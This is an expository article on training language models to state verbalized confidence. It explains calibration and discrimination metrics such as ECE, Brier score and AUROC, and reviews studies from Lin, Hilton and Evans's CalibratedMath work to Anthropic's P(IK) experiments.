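# Teaching language models to state verbalized confidence through supervised fine-tuning

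## What verbalized confidence is and how it is scored

A large language model can be prompted to state how likely its answer to a question is to be right, as in "Canberra, 95%" or "Canberra, almost certain". Researchers call this statement *verbalized confidence*. If these statements were reliable, a law firm could accept the answers at 99% and have a person check the ones at 50%. In 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to write a "verbalized probability" next to its answers. Since then, several groups have tried to make verbalized confidence reliable by training models on examples of questions, answers and suitable confidences.

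### Where the number comes from

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Under *greedy decoding*, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same question gives the same output. Under *sampling*, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so ten runs on the same question can produce several different answers.

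These probabilities already supply one kind of confidence. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, write the probability of a whole answer as a product over its tokens:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the question, y_t is the answer's t-th token, y_{<t} are the tokens before it, and π_θ is the model with weights θ. This measure works well enough on multiple-choice questions, because the answer is a single letter. Free text is harder because the model divides its probability between different wordings of the same claim, such as "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra". Xie and colleagues avoid this problem by asking the model a follow-up question, "Is this answer correct?", and dividing the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Their method still needs access to the model's probabilities, which companies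 that sell models over the internet often withhold.

Verbalized confidence is a figure, such as "95%", that the model generates as text after its answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a response as a reasoning trace r, an answer a and a confidence c, where the model draws c from π_θ(c | x, r, a). Nothing in this procedure ties the stated confidence to the token probability of the answer, so a model can give "Canberra" a probability of 0.55 and then print 95%. According to *Read Your Own Mind* (2025), there is no scientific consensus on what the stated figure represents, and a model may give answer A at 100% and then, on a second sample, answer B at 95%, which cannot both be right.

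### Supervised fine-tuning and LoRA

Developers build a chat model in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text yields a *base model*, which predicts the next token and little else. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continues the training on a smaller set of examples, each of which pairs an input with the output that the model should give. The quantity that training lowers, the loss, is usually cross-entropy:

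$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The loss is small when the model gives high probability to the tokens of the target output. To teach verbalized confidence, researchers add a *confidence label* to the target, so the model trains on "Canberra, 70%" instead of "Canberra". When similar inputs have different targets, the loss is lowest if the model's probabilities match how often each target occurs with those inputs in the data.

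Training every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory and compute. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to each selected weight matrix. Training changes only the thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, a rank-8 LoRA addition has 65,536 entries to train.

### Calibration, discrimination and the scores for them

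Take N answers. Let c_i be the confidence stated for answer i, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let z_i be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. It is perfect when

$$\Pr(z = 1 \mid c) = c$$

for every value of c that the model uses: of the answers given at 80%, 80% are right. *Discrimination* is how well the confidences rank correct answers above incorrect ones. A model can have either without the other.

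The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts the answers into B bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers n_b:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

The best possible expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. ECE depends somewhat on the choice of bins, because overconfidence and underconfidence within the same bin cancel out. Xie and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, while *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten bins of equal width, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

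The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

A model that states 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever its accuracy, which makes 0.25 a handy mark for a useless forecast.

The Brier score is also a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that its expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states c. The expected score is

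$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$$

Once the model has chosen its answer, it cannot change the first term on the right. The second term is zero only when c = p, so stating a confidence above or below p worsens the expected score. Absolute error lacks this property. With p = 0.7, stating 70% gives an expected absolute error of 0.42, and stating 100% gives 0.30, so a model trained on that score would learn to overstate its confidence. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, is also proper, and cross-entropy has the same form.

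For discrimination the standard measure is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,z_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,z_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr)$$

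Here n_1 and n_0 are the numbers of right and wrong answers, and **1**[...] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Random confidences give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the confidences matters, so halving all of them leaves AUROC unchanged.

### A worked example

Three models answer the same ten questions, and each gets six right. Model A states 60% every time. Model B states 80% on five answers, of which four are right, and 40% on the other five, of which two are right. Model C splits the answers as B does, but states 95% where B states 80% and 85% where B states 40%.

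| | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 80% on five, 40% on five | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Model C | 95% on five, 85% on five | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

A's Brier score is the average of six squared errors of 0.16 and four of 0.36, which is 0.24. B's ten squared errors add up to 4 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64 + 2 × 0.36 + 3 × 0.16 = 2.00, so its Brier score is 0.20. B's AUROC compares each of its six right answers with each of its four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. In 12 pairs the right answer has 80% confidence and the wrong one 40%, in 10 the two are tied, and in 2 the wrong answer has the higher confidence. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 10/2)/24, or about 0.71.

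A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but A is useless for deciding which answers to check. Wang and colleagues point out that a model can reach an ECE of zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. A study that reports only a fall in ECE therefore has not shown that the model's confidence distinguishes its good answers from its bad ones. The Brier score differs between A and B because it reflects both calibration and discrimination.

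Model C has the opposite fault, which is easier to repair. With some graded answers, a user can work out that C is right 80% of the time when it states 95% and 40% of the time when it states 85%, and adjust its stated confidence to match. This kind of adjustment doesn't help with A, because A states the same confidence for every answer.

A result much like Model C's has appeared in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis and state its chance of settling each. An audit left 87. The mean stated chance was 61.7%, but the model solved only nine, or 10.3%. The ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score of 0.351 was worse than if the model had stated 50% for every problem. The AUROC was still 0.714. The model solved about 5% of the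 42 problems with stated chances in the fifties and three of the eight in the eighties. The gap between stated chances and results is somewhat inflated because the model was told to list only conjectures it rated at 50% or better. The stated chances were also forecasts made before any attempt, whereas verbalized confidence normally refers to an answer already given.

### Untrained models crowd the top of the scale

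Chat models without special training in confidence often behave like Model A, but with a higher and less accurate figure. The cleanest measurement on small models comes from *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026). Cacioli publicly registered the hypotheses and thresholds before collecting the data, then gave the same 524 TriviaQA trivia questions to seven chat models with 3 to 9 billion weights, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek lines. The models used greedy decoding, and the prompt asked for an answer and then a confidence from 0 to 100.

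Averaged over the seven models, 91.7% of stated confidences were 95% or higher, which confirmed the registered prediction of more than 60%. The share ranged from 72.4% to 96.8% across models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it never stated a confidence below 50% in more than 500 answers, although most of the models answered between 59% and 76% of the questions correctly. AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, and this modest ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones depended on the few answers with confidence below the ceiling. Token probabilities barely helped predict the stated confidences. A second prompt used ten verbal classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", but it pushed the accuracy of five models below 5%, so its results can't show whether words work better or worse than numbers.

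One reason for caution is that greedy decoding prints only the most likely figure, so a model that gives "95" a probability of 0.6 and "70" a probability of 0.4 will print 95 every time. Greedy decoding cannot be the whole explanation, since Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three reasoning models and still found fewer than 5% of confidences below 50%. Another reason is that Cacioli used only one bare prompt and one kind of question. Stated confidence averaged over all seven models still correlated with question difficulty at 0.50, so training has some signal to start from, even if very little of it appears in any one model's stated confidence.

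Results for the leading commercial models are more mixed. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six of them in September 2026 on 41 questions about a folder of synthetic financial documents, with three runs per model. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers, with an average of 98.5%, and got 82.9% right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 varied its confidence more. It stated at least 90% for 97 answers, of which 94.8% were right, and a figure in the eighties for 20 answers, of which 65% were right. The sample is small, and the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong, which makes all the models look more overconfident than they were.

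Some commercial models use the whole confidence scale. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 unpublished four-choice questions to 15 models, including some that only a person who had been at a particular place on a particular day could answer. Claude Opus 4.6 stated confidences across the full range, was more accurate when it stated higher ones, and had a Brier score of 0.103. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stated nearly all its confidences either near 25% or above 80%, and scored 0.367. Random guessing at a stated 25% would have scored 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked models to name the writer of an anonymous text. Over all texts, Claude Fable 5.2 named 55% of the reviewers in a set of conference reviews and 69% of active Reddit users. It was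 right 87% of the time when it stated 25% or more, so its answers were evidently less likely to be right when it stated a lower confidence.

The same model can look well or badly calibrated depending on the task. GPT-5.6 Sol's mean confidence exceeded its accuracy by 15.6 points on Sánchez's documents but by only 0.1 points in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), and the Ultra version's was about 51 points too high on the conjectures. Difficulty probably accounts for much of this variation. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 somewhat older models and found a mean confidence of 88% against 79% accuracy, with overconfidence on the hard tests and underconfidence on the easy ones. Because stated confidence changes less than accuracy does from one set of questions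 to another, an ECE measured on one set is weak evidence about the next.

A low ECE can also occur alongside poor ranking in current products. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) reports that, on mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an ECE of 0.136 and an AUROC of 0.686, while the other three small commercial models in the comparison had AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.64.

### How earlier training can make it worse

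Part of the overconfidence may come from preference training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the chat model is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Leng and colleagues showed in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) that a reward model gave higher scores to responses that stated high confidence, even among responses marked as rejected in the preference data, so the training rewards stated confidence whether or not the answer is right.

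Studies disagree about how much of the damage this explains. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) attributes most of it to the earlier stage of instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on requests and model replies) and reports little further harm from RLHF. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models with their finished chat versions, asking for a percentage on each of the four options of a multiple-choice question. The ECE of these percentages already ranged from 0.17 to 0.52 for the base models, and the range rose to 0.41 to 0.71 for the chat versions. The comparison takes all the later training together, so it doesn't show which stage did the harm.

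Xie and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning is a good remedy for poor calibration, because cross-entropy pulls a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training data. Their own fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B cut its average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034, though they measured token probabilities, not stated percentages. Their result is probably compatible with the finding that instruction tuning may harm calibration, since ordinary instruction data consists largely of answers stated without qualification and doesn't record how often the model being trained gets such questions wrong. Data for teaching verbalized confidence has to supply that record through a confidence label on each example.

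## GPT-3 learns to state its confidence in arithmetic, 2022

The simplest way to get confidence labels is to sort questions into types, measure the model's accuracy on each type, and use that accuracy as the label for every question of that type. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) did this with GPT-3 and arithmetic in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. They fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters, through OpenAI's online fine-tuning service.

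The researchers wanted the confidence as text for practical reasons. Token probabilities depend on how an answer is worded, and a system that consults a search engine or another outside tool may have no usable probability for its output. Text also suits users without technical training, who can ask the model how sure it is.

In the preprint, Lin and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, this was the first time a model had expressed calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in natural language. The abstract published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* omits this claim, and there were near precedents. In 2020 the writer Gwern Branwen prompted GPT-3 to state its uncertainty on trivia questions. Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, worked with BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot that answered only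 about 5% of trivia questions correctly. They trained a separate classifier to estimate the chance that an answer was right, and a fine-tuned version of the chatbot then reworded the answer to sound confident or doubtful. The share of confident-sounding answers that were correct rose from 13.7% to 38.9%. Because the classifier set the level of confidence and the chatbot only supplied the wording, Lin and colleagues probably were first in the narrower sense that their fine-tuned GPT-3 produced the confidence itself.

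### CalibratedMath

The questions come from CalibratedMath, a test suite that Lin and colleagues built for the purpose. A program generates each question and checks the answer. The suite has 21 tasks in three sets. Most tasks are divided into sub-tasks by the number of digits in each operand and how the numbers are written ("1000" or "1,000"). For example, a sub-task might be adding a two-digit number to a three-digit one.

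| Set | Use in the main experiment | Tasks | Sub-tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-subtract | Training | 7 | 109 | What comes next: 4, 14, 24, 34? |
| Multiply-divide | Testing | 8 | 71 | What is 515 mod 8? |
| Multi-answer | Testing | 6 | 16 | Name any prime number smaller than 100? |

Arithmetic suited the experiment because GPT-3's ability at it was uneven and unlike a person's. GPT-3 did better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse on questions such as 2 × 3 × 7, so it could not become calibrated by copying how people express doubt about arithmetic. The experiment also needed a reasonably large model, because two smaller ones that Lin and colleagues tried were so bad at arithmetic that they would have been fairly well calibrated if they had stated 0% every time.

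Both test sets involve *distribution shift*, meaning that their questions differ from those the model trained on. Multi-answer questions differ in content, since they cover ideas such as primes and perfect squares and have many right answers. They are also easier for GPT-3, whose median accuracy was 65% on Multi-answer and 21% on Add-subtract, the training set. On many of the training sub-tasks, GPT-3 got almost every question wrong. Most of the confidence labels in training were therefore low, and a model that had only learned to state low confidence would be badly underconfident on Multi-answer. Multiply-divide uses different operations from Add-subtract but still has one right answer per question, and it was somewhat harder for GPT-3.

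### Labels from accuracy on a sub-task

For each of the 109 training sub-tasks, Lin and colleagues generated 100 random questions and had GPT-3 answer them under greedy decoding, with no worked examples in the prompt. Writing z_i = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the accuracy on sub-task T is

$$\hat{p}_T = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} z_i$$

GPT-3's accuracy on the 100 questions from each sub-task, as a whole percentage, became the label for all of those questions. In slides for a talk on the work, Lin and colleagues show the example "What is 23 − 22?", which GPT-3 answered correctly. The label is 91% because GPT-3 got 91% of the questions of that kind right. A sample of 100 gives a standard error of at most five percentage points, so the labels are decent estimates of accuracy. The training set contains roughly 10,000 of these labeled questions.

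Each training input contains the question and GPT-3's own answer, whether right or wrong, and the target output is the confidence. Every score below refers to answers GPT-3 gave before fine-tuning, so any improvement must come from better confidence estimates rather than better arithmetic.

Lin and colleagues chose supervised fine-tuning partly because it was easier to run through OpenAI's service. They considered reinforcement learning, with a reward based on a proper scoring rule, more principled and flexible. They also acknowledge that the labels for supervised training had an obvious flaw. The answer "10 × 10 = 100" might receive a low confidence label, even though the question is easy, because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong.

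The paper's training examples include similar cases. GPT-3 correctly rounded 57,368 to 57,400, but the confidence label is 19%. It wrongly gave 17 as the sum of 6, 5 and 7, and the label is higher, at 36%. *ConfTuner* (2025), which introduces a different training method, criticises labels for whole categories of question, calling it unrealistic to assume the same uncertainty for every question in a class.

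The flaw extends beyond a few odd labels because all answers within a sub-task have the same label, right or wrong, so the training loss penalises a model for telling them apart. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a sub-task of two questions, one of which GPT-3 gets right, so both are labelled 50%. A model that stated 100% for the right answer and 0% for the wrong one would have a perfect Brier score of zero but would still incur a loss against these labels. Further training would push it towards 50% on both, where its Brier score would be 0.25.

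They addressed this by stopping training early. On the training questions, they tracked the loss against the labels and the Brier score against the actual outcomes. The loss kept falling, but after about 2,700 examples the Brier score levelled off or got worse, so they stopped there. That is about a quarter of the training set, or 25 examples per sub-task on average. They used only training questions to pick the stopping point, so the choice didn't leak information from the test sets.

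Stopping fine-tuning early limits how closely GPT-3 can copy the flawed labels, but it doesn't add information that the labels lack. The labels don't show which sums of the same type are easier, so if fine-tuned GPT-3 can tell, it must be using something it learned in pretraining.

### Results on the two test sets

Lin and colleagues compared the stated percentages with three other sources of confidence. The first was the token probability of GPT-3's answer, which required no training. The second was the probability of the word "True" when the prompt asked whether the answer was true or false. They fine-tuned GPT-3 for this measure too, but trained it on whether each answer was actually correct, which avoided the flaw in the sub-task labels. The third was the single constant that gave the best Brier score on the training set. They multiplied all scores by 100, so a model that always states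 50% has a Brier score of 25. They measured calibration error as ECE, with the same number of answers in each bin.

| Source of confidence | Multi-answer: Brier | Multi-answer: ECE | Multiply-divide: Brier | Multiply-divide: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage (fine-tuned) | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Token probability of the answer (untrained) | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Probability of "True" (fine-tuned) | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
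| Constant | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

The stated percentages perform best by a wide margin on Multi-answer. On Multiply-divide they come last on both metrics, slightly behind a constant on the Brier score and far behind both token-based measures. Lin and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 remains "moderately calibrated" under distribution shift, which fits the Multi-answer results but is too favorable a description of those on Multiply-divide.

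The margin on Multi-answer is also less impressive than it looks, because all three rivals score worse than a model that always states 50%. The constant had to do badly there, since it came from a training set on which GPT-3 was much less accurate. How badly can be worked out from its two scores. For a constant c and an accuracy p, the ECE is the gap between c and p, and the Brier score is p(1 − p) plus the square of that gap. On Multi-answer this gives

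$$p(1-p) = 0.341 - 0.311^2 \approx 0.244$$

which corresponds to an average accuracy of about 58%. The same sum for Multiply-divide gives 0.146 and an average accuracy of about 18%, and the constant itself comes out at about 26%. A constant set with advance knowledge of the accuracy on each test set would therefore have scored 24.4 on Multi-answer and 14.6 on Multiply-divide. Fine-tuned GPT-3 beats that tougher standard by 2.4 points on Multi-answer and misses it by 0.9 on Multiply-divide.

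But GPT-3 had no such advance knowledge, and its average confidence still moved in the right direction. The gap between average confidence and average accuracy can't be larger than the ECE, so GPT-3's average stated confidence on Multi-answer was at least about 41%, compared with an average training label of about 26%. GPT-3 thus raised its confidence by 15 points or more on unfamiliar kinds of question that it was better at. This is the best evidence in the paper that the skill carried over, although GPT-3 remained underconfident on Multi-answer.

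Lin and colleagues report no AUROC, but their published scores show that GPT-3's stated percentages had some power to separate right answers from wrong ones on Multiply-divide too. If the percentages had been unrelated to whether the answers were right, an ECE of 19.0 would imply a Brier score of at least 14.6 + 3.6 = 18.2, apart from sampling noise, but the actual score was 15.5. The percentages therefore ranked answers better than chance, which a constant can't do. Their overall level was wrong, but that is easier to correct than poor ranking.

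The experiment doesn't establish that stated percentages generalise better than trained token probabilities, such as the "True" probability. Lin and colleagues could stop training GPT-3 to state percentages when the Brier score stopped improving, but they didn't have the same signal for the "True" probability, because its loss already used the actual outcomes. They suspect that overfitting explains the "True" probability's poor result on Multi-answer, and they suggest that a more varied training set might change the ranking.

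The stated percentages also showed signs of overfitting. Calibration was much better on the training questions than on either test set. GPT-3 also seemed to state only percentages that had appeared as training labels, so it might never output 96% if no example had that label. It had apparently learned a set of allowed outputs rather than a continuous scale.

The limits were clearer when Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on Multiply-divide instead. On Add-subtract, its stated percentages had a Brier score of 17.0, against 20.1 for a constant. On Multi-answer the score was 36.3. They count this as another success because it beat the constant (40.1) and both token-based measures (37.4 and 43.9), but a model stating 50% throughout would have done far better. The ECE of 40.7 was slightly worse than the constant's 39.5. They attribute the weak result to the training labels, which are hardly ever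 above 50% in Multiply-divide, while most Multi-answer tasks call for labels that high, so GPT-3 apparently has to be trained on high labels before it will state high confidence.

### Fifty examples in a prompt

Fine-tuning may not have added much to GPT-3's existing abilities. Lin and colleagues also tried *few-shot prompting*, which leaves the weights unchanged and puts a few solved examples in the prompt. Before each test question, they placed 1 to 50 examples from the training set, each with a question, GPT-3's answer and the sub-task label. They drew a new random set for each test question because, with a fixed set, GPT-3 tended to repeat the confidence in the last example.

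With few examples in its prompt, GPT-3 was visibly miscalibrated. Its calibration began to improve at about 25 examples, and at 50 it came close to that of the fine-tuned model on both test sets. The comparison slightly favours the prompted model, because Lin and colleagues took the fine-tuned model's single most likely figure but averaged the prompted model's five most likely tokens, weighted by their probabilities, which allows intermediate values. Averaging improved the fine-tuned model's Brier score on Multi-answer only slightly, from 22.0 to 21.5. They note that it matters more when the model has seen few examples.

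Fifty examples can't cover even half of the 109 training sub-tasks, let alone the test sets. Lin and colleagues infer that GPT-3 already had internal features related to its chance of being right, and that it learned from the examples only which features to report. This inference is reasonable, but it doesn't identify the features. A model that already represents how hard a sum looks could learn from a few examples to write low percentages beside hard sums, without any knowledge of its own answer.

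### Three tests of what GPT-3 learned

The distinction matters to Lin and colleagues because they are interested in honesty. They define an honest model as one that can communicate in natural language everything it represents internally, without misrepresenting any of it. Such a model could warn people about its own mistaken or harmful internal states. They accept that a calibrated model isn't necessarily honest, since it could be imitating a well-calibrated person, but they consider this unlikely if the model is calibrated on diverse questions. They claim that GPT-3 expresses its own, pre-existing uncertainty about its answers, and support this with three comparisons.

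Lin and colleagues reject the possibility that GPT-3 merely converts the token probability of its answer into a percentage, because the stated percentages did much better than token probabilities on Multi-answer. They add that across the sub-tasks of Multiply-divide, errors for percentages were only moderately correlated with errors for token probabilities, but highly correlated with errors for confidence in words. The Multi-answer result is persuasive, though limited. When a question has hundreds of right answers, as with "Name any number smaller than 621?", GPT-3 has to divide its probability among them, so a low token probability for "518" is little indication of whether 518 is right. GPT-3 must have used some other information to raise its confidence.

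That other information needn't be knowledge of its own answer, however. On Multiply-divide, the token probabilities did better than the percentages, with a Brier score of 10.4 against 15.5, so they contained better information about GPT-3's errors than its stated confidence did. A fully honest model, by the definition above, would have communicated that information.

The second comparison tests whether GPT-3 learned only simple rules for difficulty, such as "more digits, lower confidence". Lin and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a basic statistical model, to predict the same labels from three hand-built features: the number of digits, the operation and the number format. If GPT-3 had learned only such rules, the regression should do as well on the test sets. On Multi-answer, the Brier scores were 29.7 for the regression and 29.0 for "verbalized probability". On Multiply-divide,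 they were 17.7 for the regression and 12.7 for verbalized probability.

The figures of 29.0 and 12.7 don't belong to the percentages in the main results. They match the scores, given in an appendix, of a variant in which GPT-3 chose among five verbal labels, each standing for a band 20 points wide. Which variant one takes makes a large difference to the test:

| | Multi-answer: Brier | Lead over hand-built features | Multiply-divide: Brier | Lead over hand-built features |
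|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built features | 29.7 | – | 17.7 | – |
| GPT-3, five verbal labels | 29.0 | 0.7 | 12.7 | 5.0 |
| GPT-3, percentages | 22.0 | 7.7 | 15.5 | 2.2 |

Both variants beat the regression on both test sets, so the conclusion holds. But each has a clear lead on only one set, and a 0.7-point lead without error bars is weak evidence. Lin and colleagues describe words and numbers as performing similarly, which is roughly true on average but hides these differences.

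The regression was also a weak baseline. It was trained only on addition and subtraction, so it presumably had no way to learn how a multiplication sign or the word "prime" affects difficulty. GPT-3 may well have learned from pretraining that some operations are harder than others. A fairer baseline would account for how hard each kind of question is in general, without using any information about GPT-3's particular answer. Lin and colleagues are suitably careful in their talk slides, where they answer the question of whether GPT-3 just uses simple heuristics with "Not for heuristics we tested."

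The design of this experiment also gives a reason to expect the model to learn rules about difficulty. Lin and colleagues defined the sub-tasks by operation, number of digits and number format, the same three features they gave to the regression. A lookup table with one entry per sub-task would reproduce every training label without using any individual answer. Training on these labels therefore rewards only knowledge of question types, and sensitivity to a particular answer could appear only as a by-product.

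The third comparison tests directly for the pre-existing features. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a piece of text. Lin and colleagues obtained embeddings of questions paired with GPT-3's answers and trained a linear *probe*, a small classifier, to predict from them whether the answer was right. On Multiply-divide, the probe scored 14.0, better than the constant's 15.3. When they projected the embeddings for that set into two dimensions, right and wrong answers separated reasonably well. They take this as tentative evidence, summarized in the slides as "Maybe", that GPT-3 had learned relevant features in pretraining.

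The evidence only weakly supports even a "maybe". The embeddings came from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to judge similarity of meaning, and Lin and colleagues only expect the original model to give similar results. On Multi-answer, the probe scored 31.2, worse than always stating 50%. Most importantly, each embedding covers the question as well as the answer, so a probe that detects hard questions will separate right answers from wrong ones, because hard questions get more wrong answers.

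Mielke and colleagues had already run a control for this by training versions of their classifier on less information. With the chatbot's internal representations of both question and answer, the classifier's average logarithmic score was 0.165, where lower is better. With the question alone it was 0.180, which they describe as almost as reliable. BERT, a separate language model trained on the words without access to the chatbot's internals, scored 0.164. On those trivia questions, it predicted the chatbot's errors as well as the classifier that used the internal representations. Lin and colleagues did not run a comparable test with the answer removed.

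The most direct test would compare GPT-3's stated confidence for right and wrong answers within one sub-task, where the questions are about equally hard. The 2022 paper doesn't include this comparison. It shows that GPT-3 learned more than three crude features can capture, but not whether the rest of what it learned concerns its own answers or the questions. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, found that trained confidence follows accuracy only on questions close to the training data, which gives some reason to doubt how far such training generalizes.

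## Training on a thousand graded answers, 2022 to 2024

Lin and colleagues gave every sum of the same type the same confidence label, so GPT-3 couldn't learn from the labels which answers within a type were right. Between 2022 and 2024, two research groups supplied that information by building training sets in which each answer was graded separately. The later group found that about a thousand graded answers were enough to be useful. In their main experiments, though, both groups took the confidence from a probability computed inside the model, not from a percentage the model wrote.

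### Predicting success from the question alone

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models at Anthropic to predict whether they could answer a question before answering it. They call the predicted probability P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". The models had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters and had only been pretrained beforehand.

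For each question, the researchers sampled 30 answers and graded them against an answer key. The share that were correct is the model's *success rate* on that question. If 20 of the 30 were right, the training set received 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 copies marked "I don't know". With s for the success rate and q for the predicted probability, the average cross-entropy over the copies is

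$$L = -\bigl[s\log q + (1-s)\log(1-q)\bigr]$$

This loss is lowest at q = s, about 67% here, so the model learns a probability between 0 and 1 from the conflicting labels. Because the training examples don't include the sampled answers, P(IK) predicts only how likely the model is to answer the question correctly, and it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

Kadavath and colleagues also tried verbalized confidence. They trained the model to answer "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with a percentage from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They hoped a model trained this way would do much better on a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. Early experiments showed no major gains, so they switched to a *value head*, a small extra output layer that converts the model's activations at the last token of the question into a single probability,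 and trained it together with the whole model. They published no scores for verbalized confidence and thought it worth revisiting, so their switch is only weak evidence against it.

On the kind of question used in training, the method worked well. The 52-billion-parameter model, trained on trivia from TriviaQA, was very well calibrated on new TriviaQA questions and had an AUROC of 0.864. The researchers then tested it on four other tasks, and also trained a second version on trivia plus three of those tasks:

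| Test questions | Trained on trivia: AUROC | Trained on trivia: Brier | Trained on four tasks: AUROC | Trained on four tasks: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing word in a story (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School math problems (GSM8K), in neither training set | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

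For these Brier scores, a question counts as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right. This makes the scores look somewhat better than they would if each answer were scored separately. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and states 60% confidence, it scores 0.16 by this method but would average 0.24 on individual answers.

The trivia-trained model ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its Brier score on them was more than four times that of the model trained on arithmetic. Most of that gap must come from the level of the confidences, since the AUROCs are close. On new tasks the model was mostly underconfident. This was worst on LAMBADA, where P(IK) was low for almost every question and the Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 50% would give.

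Training on more tasks helped even on GSM8K, which neither version had trained on. AUROC rose from 0.624 to 0.752, and calibration improved, although the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. The GSM8K Brier scores are not very informative, because the model got most of the problems wrong and could score well by predicting that every answer was wrong.

Later researchers have also found partial transfer. *No Answer Needed*, by Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), trained linear probes on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, using activations recorded after the model read the question but before it began to answer. Probes trained on trivia predicted success on other knowledge datasets better than the models' verbalized predictions did. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports "a degree of generalization" for P(IK) classifiers trained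 only on ARC, a set of school science questions.

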